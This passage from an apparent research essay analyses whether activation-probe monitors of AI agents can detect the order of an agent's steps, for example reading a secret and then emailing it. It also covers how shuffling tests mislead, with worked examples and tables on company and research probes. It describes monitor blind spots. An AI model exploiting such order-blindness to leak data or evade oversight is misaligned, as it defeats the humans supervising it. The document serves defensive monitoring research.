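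Similarly, an order-sensitive readout can beat an order-blind one even when I(Y; T | B) is zero, because the order of the steps may be hard to recover from the bag but easy to use when the monitor receives it directly. The advantage then reflects the limits of the order-blind readout, and a better probe or layer might remove it.

How much a small probe finds depends partly on how strongly the history affects the activation. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.2 the current token contributes far more to an activation than the tokens before it. Its attack recovers each token from that token's activation without using the preceding ones. A small contribution can still be easy to read, as in the matched pairs (98%), where both members ended in the same token and only the history varied. In an ordinary training set,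 the probe has to find the effect of history among much larger differences between tokens.

Averaging over a step can make that harder. Suppose the secret raises a probe's total, before the logistic function, by 6 at the five tokens of the recipient's address and leaves the step's other 495 tokens unchanged. The maximum can rise by the full 6, but the mean rises by only 5 × 6 / 500 = 0.06. If the secret instead raised every token's total by 0.5, the mean would rise by the full 0.5, and averaging would smooth out random variation between tokens. The injectivity theorem covers activations at single tokens, so it does not settle whether averages preserve the order, let alone whether a linear probe could read it from them.

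A more powerful readout needs more data, so it is not a complete solution. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from N examples. The bound is larger for more flexible families of classifiers and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples. With only a few dozen bad trajectories, a flexible readout may fit chance patterns in the training set before it learns to detect that an email followed a secret.

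### Activations also encode position

An activation can also reveal where in a sequence it falls. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, gave small language models lists of 20 objects, each paired with a box, and trained a linear probe to recover each pair's place in the list from the activation at the box's name. The probe was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, for a model with rotary position encoding in every layer. This common method rotates the vectors compared in attention by an angle that depends on position. Accuracy fell to 82.7% in a model that used the encoding only in layers with a short attention window. Newer designs that restrict position encoding may therefore make the order of steps somewhat harder to read, though the probe still recovered most positions here.

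Position in running text seems to be harder to read than place in a list. In *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a linear probe assigned tokens from 128-token passages to the correct one of 16 position ranges 37% of the time, against 6% by chance. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) shows that in very long contexts with rotary encoding, a shift of one token can change an attention score too little to distinguish neighbouring positions. Steps are usually hundreds of tokens long, so this should be less of a problem for a monitor that only has to distinguish early steps from late ones than for a task that depends on adjacent words.

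A pointwise probe can therefore learn position without a step number as input, and it may score late steps higher if most attacks in its training set come late. The mean or maximum of those scores doesn't depend on their order, but the monitor would still be using position.

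## Which readouts can see order

Each activation may reflect the steps before it, but a monitor still has to turn many activations into one score, and the readout may discard their arrangement. To judge the readout alone, keep the stored activations or scores fixed and permute them without rerunning the language model. Two sequences of step scores will serve as a test:

A = (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1)

B = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8)

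Sequences A and B contain the same four scores, but the high scores are next to each other in A and far apart in B. A readout that gives different outputs for A and B is sensitive to order. One that gives the same output for both may still respond to order in other sequences.

Most published probes combine tokens, not steps. A readout that ignores the order of tokens also ignores the order of steps, because reordering steps also reorders tokens. But a readout can depend heavily on the order of neighbouring tokens and still hardly change when whole steps move.

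### Means, maxima and covariances

The mean, (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n, is 0.475 for both sequences, and the maximum is 0.9 for both. The softmax-weighted mean lies between the two. It gives high scores more weight:

score = Σ wᵢ sᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. A very large τ gives the plain mean and a τ close to zero gives the maximum. With τ = 0.2, both A and B score about 0.85. Each weight depends on its step's score and on a total over all the scores, so reordering the steps doesn't change the result.

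Covariance is a richer statistic, but it is order-blind too. Let zᵢ be the vector of features at token i and m the mean of these vectors. The covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − m)(zᵢ − m)ᵀ

and it records which features tend to rise at the same tokens. Suppose two tokens have the features (1, 1) and (0, 0) in one text, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in another. The mean is (0.5, 0.5) in both. The covariance between the two features is +0.25 in the first text, where they occur together, and −0.25 in the second, where they occur apart. Swapping the two tokens leaves both figures as they were.

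*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses covariance in one of its probes for deception and sabotage. At each token, this probe joins the activations from six layers into one vector and projects it to a small number of dimensions. It then applies a linear classifier to the mean of the projected vectors and to features uᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix of those vectors across tokens and u and v are learned directions. Each feature measures how activations along u and v vary together. The probe can therefore detect that two patterns occur at the same tokens, which a probe on the mean alone cannot, but it can't detect whether one came before the other.

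A lagged covariance, which pairs each input with the next one, would be sensitive to order. In the secret-and-email example, let r be 1 at a step that reads the secret and e be 1 at a step that sends an email. The sum of rₜ · eₜ₊₁ is 1 if the email comes right after the reading and 0 if the email comes first. But if a routine step comes between them, the sum is 0 in either order.

### Attention with a fixed query

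Attention pooling, in its simplest form, does not use order. It is the readout people most often misjudge. They assume it uses order because an attention probe takes in a whole sequence, learns which tokens to emphasise, and shares its name with the mechanism that lets a language model connect a word to its context.

Alfano and colleagues write one head of such a probe as

u = Σ exp(q · zᵢ) (v · zᵢ) / Σ exp(q · zᵢ)

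where training chooses the query vector q and the value vector v, and both stay the same at every position. The query determines how much weight a token gets, and the value determines what the token contributes. Inside a language model, by contrast, each token produces its own query, and most models also encode positions.

For a session with one reading of the secret, R, and one email, E, the formula gives

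u = (exp(q · R) (v · R) + exp(q · E) (v · E)) / (exp(q · R) + exp(q · E))

whichever came first. No choice of q and v can help, because addition has the same result in either order. In the terms of *Deep Sets*, φ maps each token to the pair of numbers exp(q · z)(v · z) and exp(q · z), and ρ divides the first total by the second. Extra heads add more totals of the same kind. A neural network applied to each token beforehand does not help either, as long as it processes every token separately.

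The probe also resembles a mean at the start of training. In *attention probes*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the query starts at zero, so every token has the same weight, exp(0) = 1. Training therefore begins from the plain mean and moves away from it only as far as this reduces the training loss.

Activations can also encode position, so training may make q give more weight to late tokens. The readout still doesn't depend on the order of the stored activations, because each one keeps the same weight when they are rearranged.

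Alfano and colleagues call a probe stateful if it uses information from earlier positions, for example through smoothing, attention or recurrence, and stateless if it scores each token from the current activation alone. Fixed-query attention is stateful by this definition because it keeps two running totals and updates them with each token. But the totals don't record when each contribution was added, so a probe can be stateful without being sensitive to order.

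An order-blind readout can become order-sensitive when the monitor reports a score after every token and the operator acts on the highest one so far. The running mean is 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.475 for A and 0.9, 0.5, 0.37, 0.475 for B. The final values agree, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.7 would go off at the first step of B and never in A. The maximum of the running means therefore depends on order, although each mean does not, and the same is true of fixed-query attention. This order-sensitivity is mostly a side effect of averaging, since a high score counts for more when few scores precede it. A running maximum avoids the problem because it reaches 0.9 in both sequences, though sooner in B.

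### The last token, windows and decay

The last score is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B, and it depends on order only through which input comes last. EleutherAI found that probes on the mean usually beat probes on the last token in one group of datasets and usually did worse in another.

A rolling mean averages each score with its recent predecessors. For a window of K inputs, the readout is

score = max over t of (sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + sₜ) / K

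With K = 2, the rolling means of A are 0.5, 0.85 and 0.45, and those of B are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.45, so the maximum is 0.85 for A and 0.5 for B. This readout is higher when high scores come close together, which is useful if one high score is probably noise and two in a row are not.

However, the maximum of the rolling mean stays the same when a sequence is reversed, because the same scores remain next to each other. If A runs backwards, as (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1), the maximum is still 0.85. A reading followed by an email therefore gives the same maximum as an email followed by a reading, if the two step scores stay the same.

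A windowed readout's sensitivity to step order depends on the length of the window. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* uses a window of 40 tokens. If an agent's steps are 500 tokens long, most windows lie inside a single step. Only the 39 windows that cross each boundary, about 8% of the total, can change when whole steps move. The readout is therefore sensitive to order, but almost entirely to the order of words within a step.

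*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared six readouts on recognising conversations that could have serious consequences. The three best were attention pooling, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean, all of which ignore token order. The last token did consistently worse, and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best three only on a dataset of medical dialogues. The researchers suggest that these three did well because they use all the tokens. The plain mean did best when training data were scarce. These results are weak evidence about order, because the readouts differ in other ways and the task was not to find a sequence of actions.

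An exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window with gradual forgetting:

eₜ = (1 − α) eₜ₋₁ + α sₜ

With α = 0.5 and a start at 0, A gives 0.05, 0.475, 0.638 and finally 0.369. B gives 0.45, 0.275, 0.188 and finally 0.494. Writing out the final value shows where the difference comes from:

e₄ = s₁/16 + s₂/8 + s₃/4 + s₄/2

The EMA weights each score by its position alone, with the latest score weighted most, so order affects it only through recency. Unlike the rolling mean, the EMA can distinguish a sequence from its reverse. For example, reversing B raises the weight of its 0.9 from 1/16 to 1/2.

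The maximum rolling mean is higher for A, but the final EMA is higher for B, so which sequence looks worse depends on the readout. If the operator uses the EMA's highest value instead of its last, A again scores higher, at 0.64 against 0.49. We can't infer from a readout's order sensitivity which orders will raise its score, or whether those orders are the dangerous ones.

In a token-level EMA with α = 0.01, a token's weight falls to 0.7% of its original value after 500 more tokens, so the final score of a long trajectory depends almost entirely on the last step.

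Attention pooling can use windows and decay as well. One way to add decay is to lower a token's weight according to its age:

weight of token i at time t = exp(q · zᵢ − λ(t − i))

If q is zero and λ = ln 2, each input counts half as much as the next. Applied to the step scores, this gives 0.39 for A and 0.53 for B, the same as the EMA after correcting for its start at 0. With a trained query, a token's weight depends on both its content and its recency. For λ = 0.01, a token whose q · z is higher by 5 can be 500 tokens older and still have the same weight. An important event can therefore affect the probe's output for longer than a trivial one, but the probe still cannot make an email's importance depend on whether a reading came before it.

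### Causal attention without positions

That relation becomes available when the readout itself uses causal attention, as the language model does. The output at token t is again a weighted sum, but token t now supplies the query, so the weight of token i is proportional to

exp(query(zₜ) · key(zᵢ)), for i ≤ t

Training can make the query of an email token match the key of a token from the secret. The email token can attend to that token only if the agent has already read the secret. The formula contains no position numbers, so all the information about order comes from the causal mask, the condition i ≤ t.

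In a one-layer readout, the output at the final token carries less information about order, because it depends only on that token and the collection of earlier ones. Permuting the earlier tokens leaves it unchanged. A one-layer readout therefore benefits from the mask only if it also uses its outputs at other positions, for example by taking the maximum over all of them. With several layers, the output at the final token can depend on the order of the earlier tokens, because it can draw on earlier outputs that already reflect what came before them. If the mask is removed and the outputs are averaged, the result does not depend on order, however many layers the readout has.

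Alfano and colleagues tested a causal attention readout with one layer, eight heads and no positional embeddings. It can in principle connect two events at any distance, but a rare event shares the attention weight with all the other tokens. Their training conversations had a median length of 18,600 tokens. If all the other tokens in a conversation of that length match the query equally well, one token's match score must be higher by about ln 18,600, or 9.8, for it to receive half the total weight.

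The causal readout also needs more computation per token as the session gets longer. They estimate that a fixed-query probe needs about 656,000 arithmetic operations per token at any session length. Their formula for the causal readout gives about 10 million per token in a session of median length, and 114 million at their limit of roughly 221,000 tokens. They also tried a compromise in which each token attends to the latest 2,048 tokens and to a single summary of everything earlier.

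The most flexible probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues built is a small transformer. Each of its blocks attends causally across tokens and then in both directions across layers, so the design is sensitive to order. After each tool call, the researchers insert a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, followed by a ready-made answer. The probe receives only the activations from this question and answer. It can use the order of the words in them, but information about the order of the agent's steps can reach it only through the language model that computed the activations.

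### Recurrent readouts

A recurrent readout keeps a fixed number of values, its state, and updates them with each input. The minGRU is a simple version, and Alfano and colleagues use it in the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Reflection AI's model Beam for cyber misuse. Its update is

gₜ = σ(W zₜ + b)

cₜ = U zₜ + d

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + gₜ ⊙ cₜ

Here mₜ is the state, cₜ is the candidate for the new state, and gₜ holds a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. The sign ⊙ means number-by-number multiplication. A gate near 0 keeps the old value, and a gate near 1 overwrites it.

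If the gate is always equal to α, the last line becomes

mₜ = (1 − α) mₜ₋₁ + α cₜ

which is an exponential moving average of the candidates. With α = 0.5 and the step scores as candidates, the minGRU gives the same 0.37 for A and 0.49 for B. A recurrent network whose gate barely varies thus uses order only as recency, despite its more elaborate design.

A gate that depends on content can do much more. The final state is

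mₙ = Σ gᵢ (1 − gᵢ₊₁) … (1 − gₙ) cᵢ

so an input's influence depends on its own gate and on every gate after it. Two numbers in the state are enough to recognise the leaked secret. One starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent reads the secret, and keeps that value because its gate is 0 at all other times. The other has a gate of 1 throughout, and its candidate is 1 at an email and 0 elsewhere. Their sum reaches 2 only at an email that follows a reading, whatever the number of steps in between. An ordinary logistic output and a maximum over time then complete the monitor. The first number is the one bit of memory in Schneider's monitor.

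The logistic function never makes a gate exactly 0, and even a constant gate of 0.001 leaves less than 1% of the original value after 5,000 tokens. Keeping half of it over 18,600 tokens requires the gate to stay at or below about 0.00004. A minGRU can learn gates this small, but only if training rewards it for retaining information about events that far back.

A recurrent network may also learn during training to depend only weakly on order. Suppose the gate equals the current score, so that high scores overwrite the state and low ones leave it nearly intact. A then ends at 0.73 and B at 0.78, a gap about a third as large as with the constant gate. This readout is order-sensitive by definition, but it behaves rather like a maximum that decays slowly.

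The Iris Cyber Probe first reduces each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 features, then updates a state of 128 numbers. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters and uses 5% more arithmetic per token than the fixed-query probe, so a probe can be sensitive to order without much extra computation. It also located harm better than the fixed-query probe did.

LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, keep a separate memory c and control it with three gates:

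cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The gate f controls forgetting, i controls writing and o controls output. These gates and the new content c̃ₜ depend on both the previous output hₜ₋₁ and the current input. An LSTM can therefore treat the same event differently depending on earlier events, for example by storing an email's recipient only if the agent has read a secret. What a single minGRU layer writes depends only on the current input, so earlier steps can affect it only through what the language model has put into that activation.

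State-space models such as Mamba-2 also carry a running state. In simplified form,

Hₜ = aₜ Hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜᵀ

yₜ = Hₜᵀ kₜ

where the current token determines the decay aₜ, what the model writes (bₜ and xₜ) and what it retrieves (kₜ). If aₜ is constant and below 1, old inputs fade exponentially. If aₜ is always 1, the state is an ordinary sum and therefore order-blind, though the output at each token still depends on which inputs have arrived by then. The version that Alfano and colleagues tested also mixes each token with its three predecessors before the update, which gives it direct access to local order.

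### Trend and volatility

A designer can also choose the features by hand and pass them to a small classifier. The trend of a score is usually the slope of the best-fitting line:

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here t̄ and s̄ are the means of the step numbers and the scores. The slope depends on order, but it is −0.01 for A and −0.03 for B, so it hardly distinguishes them. A straight line cannot describe a sequence that rises and then falls. The average change from one step to the next is even cruder because the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the first and last.

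"Volatility" sometimes means the standard deviation of the scores, which ignores order and is 0.38 for both sequences. It can also mean the average size of the change between neighbouring steps, which depends on order and is 0.53 for A and 0.50 for B. A paper that reports a benefit from volatility can show a benefit from order only if its definition depends on order. Similarly, both sequences have two scores above 0.5, but the longest run of such scores is two in A and one in B.

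### The probes that companies have built

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all described activation probes in 2026, and none of the three uses a plain mean or maximum over the whole text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents linear probes with smoothed logits, which are the scores before the logistic function. Alfano and colleagues list the smoothing as a rolling mean or an exponential moving average. The probe scores each token separately, so its readout depends on order only through the smoothing.

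Anthropic also trains these probes with a softmax-weighted loss, which concentrates training on the tokens most relevant to the label. The probe can therefore confidently rate the beginning of an exchange as harmless even if later text makes the exchange harmful. The weighting applies only during training and gives the finished probe no memory of order. Alfano and colleagues use a closely related loss in which the weights depend on the tokens' smoothed scores, not on their positions.

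Google's design from Kramár and colleagues applies attention pooling inside sliding windows and takes the maximum over the windows. Reordering tokens within one window does not change that window's average, but moving tokens between windows can change the final score. Like the rolling mean, this readout depends on which tokens are close together, not on which came first. It suits finding a short harmful passage in a long text, where the order of distant steps may not matter.

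According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's November 2026 probe combines fixed-query attention with decay. The decay makes recency matter in a readout that would otherwise ignore order. They describe Kelp, a 2025 monitor that scores text as the model produces it, as a GRU-style recurrence; the GRU is the network that the minGRU simplifies. Of these five designs, only Kelp and the Iris Cyber Probe can learn which earlier events to retain and when to overwrite them.

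The table gives the verdict for each readout. Where the result depends on trained weights, it has no values for A and B.

| Readout | A | B | Order it can use | Company or research probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.475 | 0.475 | None | |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | None | |
| Softmax-weighted mean, τ = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | None | |
| Variance (covariance for vectors) | 0.14 | 0.14 | None | Covariance probe in *Telling FIBS* |
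| Fixed-query attention | Same as B | Same as A | None | |
| Last score | 0.1 | 0.8 | Which input is last | |
| Maximum rolling mean, two steps | 0.85 | 0.50 | Closeness, without direction | Anthropic (rolling mean) |
| Attention in windows, then maximum | – | – | Closeness, without direction | Google |
| Final EMA, α = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.49 | Recency | Anthropic (EMA) |
| Fixed-query attention with decay, q = 0 | 0.39 | 0.53 | Recency | OpenAI |
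| Causal attention, no positions | – | – | What came before each token | |
| minGRU, GRU or LSTM | – | – | Recency up to long-range order, depending on training | Iris Cyber Probe, Kelp |
| State-space model | – | – | Recency up to long-range order, depending on training | |
| Slope | −0.01 | −0.03 | Overall trend | |
| Standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.38 | None | |
| Mean change between neighbours | 0.53 | 0.50 | Neighbouring pairs | |

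## How shuffling tests work and how they mislead

A shuffling test reorders the steps of each trajectory at random and measures how much less accurately a monitor then separates bad cases from harmless ones. This drop in accuracy is easy to misread, because it can be large even though order adds almost nothing to detection, and it can be zero even when order determines every label.

### Shuffling at test time and retraining

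The simplest test leaves the trained monitor as it is. The researcher scores the test trajectories in their original order, permutes the steps of each one at random, and scores them again with the same weights. The fall in AUROC measures how strongly this particular monitor responds to order. To estimate how much order adds, the researcher trains another monitor of the same design on shuffled trajectories and tests it on shuffled trajectories too. The two tests can disagree widely, as in these invented results:

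| Training data | Test data | AUROC (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| In order | In order | 0.90 |
| In order | Shuffled | 0.70 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.88 |

Shuffling the steps at test time lowers the monitor's score by 0.20, but a monitor trained and tested on shuffled steps scores only 0.02 below the original. The original monitor therefore used order, even though detection hardly needed it. This could happen if the agent's last step is usually a report to the user and lies are easiest to detect there. Training on ordered data can then produce a monitor that relies almost entirely on the last step and fails when shuffling puts another step there. A monitor trained on shuffled data has to learn to recognise the report in any position, which works nearly as well.

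Some of the 0.20 may also arise because the monitor's training data included no shuffled trajectories, and classifiers often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. The dispute over word order on GLUE arose in the same way.

The result from the retrained monitor holds only for the design tested. If the readout is a mean of step scores, both losses are zero, even for the secret-and-email sessions, where the order of steps determines every label.

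### Why a set model is the better comparison

A sequence model retrained on shuffled data has to learn from examples that order is irrelevant. Twenty steps can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and training covers very few of them. A set model, such as the sum-based model in *Deep Sets*, gives the same output for every order by construction. The fairest comparison is therefore between a sequence model trained on steps in their original order and a set model of similar size, with the same inputs and the same amount of tuning. If the sequence model trained on shuffled data does worse than the set model, the gap is a training problem and shouldn't be counted as part of the value of order.

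An experiment on garden-path sentences shows how much can depend on this. The opening of such a sentence invites a wrong reading, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell". In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) gave garden-path sentences to the language model RoBERTa one word at a time. RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions, so each new word changes the activations of earlier tokens. Storer and Zimmerman recorded these changes and trained a small convolutional network on them to tell garden-path sentences from unambiguous versions.

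The network averaged about 98.5% accuracy on validation sentences over 100 training runs. When they retrained it on shuffled movements, it quickly overfitted and reached only about 56%. Storer and Zimmerman conclude that the original network relied on features that depend on order. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the task requires order. If eₜ is the activation after t words, the movements add up to

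(e₂ − e₁) + (e₃ − e₂) + … + (eₙ − eₙ₋₁) = eₙ − e₁

in any order. A set model that simply added them would have the difference between the activation for the complete sentence and the activation at the start. That might well be enough, because the unambiguous versions often contain an extra word such as "that". Without a set model, we can't tell whether the 56% reflects the value of order or the difficulty of training a convolutional network on shuffled input.

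De la Jara and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their work on paths through the layers of image models. They tried more complex sequence models, including recurrent and attention networks with about as many parameters as their simple one-step predictor, but none was consistently better at detecting unfamiliar images. Because the one-step predictor also receives the layers in order, this comparison shows only that the added complexity didn't help.

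### Partial shuffles and reversal

A full shuffle destroys every grade of order at once. Milder rearrangements keep some of it, as the six steps of the invented run show:

| Rearrangement | Resulting order | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle within blocks of three | 2 3 1, 6 4 5 | Rough position |
| Move whole blocks | 4 5 6, 1 2 3 | Order inside each block |
| Reverse | 6 5 4 3 2 1 | Which steps are neighbours |
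| Full shuffle | 5 1 6 2 4 3 | Little beyond the bag |

If a monitor's performance drops little when the researcher shuffles within blocks but a lot when the researcher moves whole blocks, the monitor depends on position or long-range order. O'Connor and Andreas used this method on words and sentences. For an agent, the smallest unit to move should normally be a whole step, because shuffling the tokens inside a step also destroys the language, and that alone may make a monitor fail.

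Reversing the steps of a trajectory helps distinguish monitors that depend on the direction of the steps from those that depend only on which steps are close together. Reversal usually changes an exponential moving average but never the maximum of a rolling mean. The test is useful when applied to an already trained monitor, but retraining on reversed trajectories proves little. Reversal loses no information, so a model that can process a sequence equally well from either end should fully recover its performance after retraining.

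A related test trains predictors in both directions. De la Jara and colleagues did this for the layers of image models and found that predicting an earlier layer from a later one was easier than the reverse in every case, with all five types of predictor. They therefore interpret their results as evidence that neighbouring layers are connected, not of a forward direction in time.

They also ran a test they call identity shuffling, which pairs a layer's activation for one image with the previous layer's activation for another image. The predictor's R², the share of variation it explains, was between 0.30 and 0.77 before shuffling and just below zero after. The equivalent for agents would be to swap steps between trajectories. This would test whether a monitor detects that steps belong together, which it could do without using their order.

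### Moving stored activations or running the model again

A researcher can shuffle an agent's steps by reordering either the activations or the text. To reorder the activations, the researcher runs the language model once on the original transcript, stores the activations and permutes them. Each vector still reflects the context in which it was computed. In the invented run, moving the activations of step 6 to the front doesn't remove the influence of the failed download and the fabricated file, because the model computed those activations after processing both.

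This procedure tests only the readout. The probe that detects a leaked secret from the email step alone gives that step a high score wherever the shuffle puts its activation. If the readout takes the maximum score across steps, the monitor therefore performs just as well after the shuffle.

Permuting the text and running the model again removes the context that activations inherited from the original order, but it creates transcripts unlike any real session. Results appear before the commands that produced them, and the agent refers to errors that have not happened yet. A monitor may do worse because it has lost the order or because the text no longer makes sense. It may also flag harmless trajectories, since a summary of a file that doesn't exist yet looks like a fabrication. The labels may also become wrong. If an agent leaks a secret by reading it and then emailing it, and the shuffle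 puts the email first, the session is no longer a leak and a low score is correct. A cleaner test swaps two steps only where both orders are plausible, and labels each version separately.

Computing each step's activations from that step alone is another way to remove the context. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, used both kinds of activation in a study of how steering changes a model's responses. They split 2,550 responses into 29,484 segments and encoded each segment either cumulatively, together with the text before it, or in isolation. They then treated the segments of a response as points on a path and measured how similar the paths were for responses to the same instruction, in the original order and after shuffling. Each measurement has two figures:

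| Property of the path | Encoding | Shuffled | In order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Isolated | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.37 |
| Curvature | Cumulative | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| Velocity | Isolated | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.37 |
| Velocity | Cumulative | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.31 / 0.38 |

Velocity is the change from one segment to the next, and curvature measures how sharply the path bends across three points. With isolated segments, the similarity in curvature depends almost entirely on order. With cumulative segments, most of the similarity remains after shuffling, which Jafari and colleagues attribute to the context each segment has accumulated. Someone who saw only the cumulative result might conclude that order hardly matters for curvature.

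By contrast, shuffling nearly eliminates the similarity in velocity under both encodings, so how much similarity remains depends on the statistic as well as the activations. The experiment compares the shapes of paths and doesn't test detection, but the same design could be used for monitors. Training a monitor on each combination of contextual or isolated activations with ordered or shuffled input would help separate the effect of context already present in the activations from the readout's own use of order.

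### Shuffles that cannot change the score

Because a maximum ignores order, shuffling its inputs can only confirm the arithmetic. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, make this point about their own control. They tried to predict wrong answers to school mathematics problems from signs of instability in a model's reasoning, using the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Their signal at token t is

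Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ

where Dₜ measures how far the probabilities have shifted since the previous token and Hₜ is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score for an answer is the largest Iₜ. They ran two shuffles on 300 answers from Llama-3.2-1B. One permuted the finished values of Iₜ, and the other permuted the probability distributions and then recomputed Iₜ.

| Score | AUROC in order | Values shuffled | Distributions shuffled |
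|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over the whole answer | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.652 |
| Maximum over the first 50 tokens | 0.664 | 0.617 | 0.641 |

The 0.657 in the middle column was certain before the test was run. Shuffling the distributions can change the score, because Dₜ compares neighbouring distributions, but here it made almost no difference.

The second row suggests at most that early tokens are more informative, although it looks more like an effect of order. The researchers shuffled the whole answer, so they compared the first 50 tokens with a random 50. In an answer of 128 tokens, the longest they allowed, each token had a 39% chance of landing in the first 50 after the shuffle. Shuffling the values only within the first 50 tokens would not have changed the maximum.

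The difference may also be noise. The model got only about 37 of the 300 problems right, and the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.664 runs from 0.545 to 0.769. An interval for the difference between the two scores on the same answers would be more informative, and could be narrower. Chen and colleagues also used a single shuffle per answer, so their figures don't show how much the result varies between shuffles.

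### Shuffles that change more than order

The opposite problem appears in Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026), in *TRACTA*, a benchmark of invented crisis scenarios. Each scenario runs for 96 time steps. A recurrent network receives one row of 40 numbers per time step, which describe the state of things like ports and fuel supplies. It has to warn of a dangerous pattern some steps ahead, detect a current pattern, or classify the whole run. The researchers shuffled the rows differently for each task:

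| Task | Rows they shuffled | Macro-F1 in order | Macro-F1 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The eight rows in each window | 0.686 | 0.675 |
| Pattern detection | All 96 rows, before cutting windows | 0.785 | 0.542 |
| Run classification | All 96 rows | 0.787 | 0.731 |

The large fall in pattern detection may not be due to the loss of order, because the researchers shuffled the run before cutting the windows at their original places. On average, each eight-row window keeps fewer than one of its original rows (8 × 8 / 96 ≈ 0.7). The rest come from other times in the run, including later ones, while the label stays the same. Romei de Socio and colleagues say that this shuffle changes the content of the windows and cannot isolate an effect of order.

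Early warning is the better test because every window keeps its own rows. The loss from shuffling there is only 0.011, but this figure still needs careful interpretation because half the numbers in each row describe an accumulated state that includes the effects of earlier events. Shuffling the rows leaves that history inside each row, just as moving stored activations does.

### One permutation for every case

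A shuffle removes order only if it differs from case to case. Suppose the researcher rearranges every six-step trajectory as 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 3. The fifth step now always comes first, and a retrained network can learn that. If P is the fixed permutation, then

I(Y; P(T)) = I(Y; T)

because anyone who knows P can undo it. Retraining may still give a lower score, for example if related steps now stand too far apart for a short window, but the information is all there.

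De la Jara and colleagues found that their predictors worked about as well when they rearranged the layers in a fixed way. They conclude that the predictors don't depend on the literal numbering of the layers, but note that the result doesn't show whether order adds anything beyond an unordered collection.

A researcher can use a fixed permutation by accident. If a program resets its random number generator to the same seed before shuffling each trajectory, all trajectories of equal length get the same permutation. Deriving the seed from each trajectory's identifier avoids this.

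### Position and length

Activations can encode a step's position, so a set model, which receives the steps without their order, may still recover part of that order and perform nearly as well as the ordered model. The gap between the two models then understates how useful order is. Timestamps have the same effect, since a set model that receives them can in principle sort the steps.

Position can also make order seem more useful than it is, for example when all the attacks in a collection come late. A weighted average with one learned weight per position can test for this. If it performs as well as the ordered model, position is enough to explain that model's advantage.

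Length is harder to notice, because shuffling doesn't change it. If bad trajectories are longer than harmless ones, a monitor can get a high AUROC by responding to length and keep it under every shuffle. The researcher might then conclude that the monitor recognises bad steps in any order, when it may hardly use their content. Storer and Zimmerman suspect that length also explains another of their results. When they tracked the first token of the ambiguous region, their network reached 94.8% accuracy on validation sentences but only 54.9% on a separate collection, where the sentences were much longer.

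Some measures of timing also depend on the length of the answer. Chen and colleagues divided the position of an answer's most unstable token by the answer's length. In a set of 100 answers, those whose instability peaked in the first quarter were right 46% of the time, compared with 14% (only 2 of 14) for those whose instability peaked in the second half. To reduce the influence of length, the researchers repeated the analysis within the first 50 tokens. Accuracy was 54% for early peaks, 47% for middle ones and 28% for late ones, so timing still appeared to matter.

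### Ceilings and floors

If a set model has an AUROC of 0.99, an ordered model can improve on it by at most 0.01, even if using order would correct all the remaining errors. Harder test cases can reveal a difference between the two models. Comparing their detection rates at a low false positive rate can too, and it did for the sessions with secrets and wiped backups.

Shuffling can't lower a monitor's score much if the score is already close to chance. One component of the signal that Chen and colleagues used, Dₜ, depends on which tokens are neighbours, and its maximum alone had an AUROC of only 0.511. The maximum entropy, which doesn't depend on neighbours, reached 0.650. Shuffling the distributions could do little damage because the order-sensitive component contributed so little. The small loss therefore doesn't show that a better measure of change would be equally insensitive to order.

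### Counting trajectories, not tokens

Tokens, steps and windows from the same trajectory are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes small differences look certain. A standard approximation for the effective number of samples is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where N is the number of windows, m the number per trajectory, and r the correlation between windows from the same trajectory. Romei de Socio and colleagues cut 49,200 early-warning windows from 200 runs, or 246 per run, and neighbouring windows share seven of their eight rows. If r were 0.1, those windows would be worth about 1,900 independent ones. If r were 0.5, they would be worth about 400.

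Rare events make the problem worse. The rarest pattern in the test set appears in 34 of the 2,580 cases at the shortest warning time. A pattern must last at least four steps to count, so the 34 cases come from at most eight episodes.

The researchers therefore resampled whole runs from the test set at random with replacement, recalculated the score, and repeated this 1,000 times. For run classification in the original order, the average 95% range was 0.62 to 0.92, and the shuffled score of 0.731 lies well inside it. For pattern detection, the ranges don't overlap (0.67 to 0.86 in order, 0.49 to 0.59 shuffled), but the shuffle also changed the windows' contents, so the difference can't be attributed to order alone.

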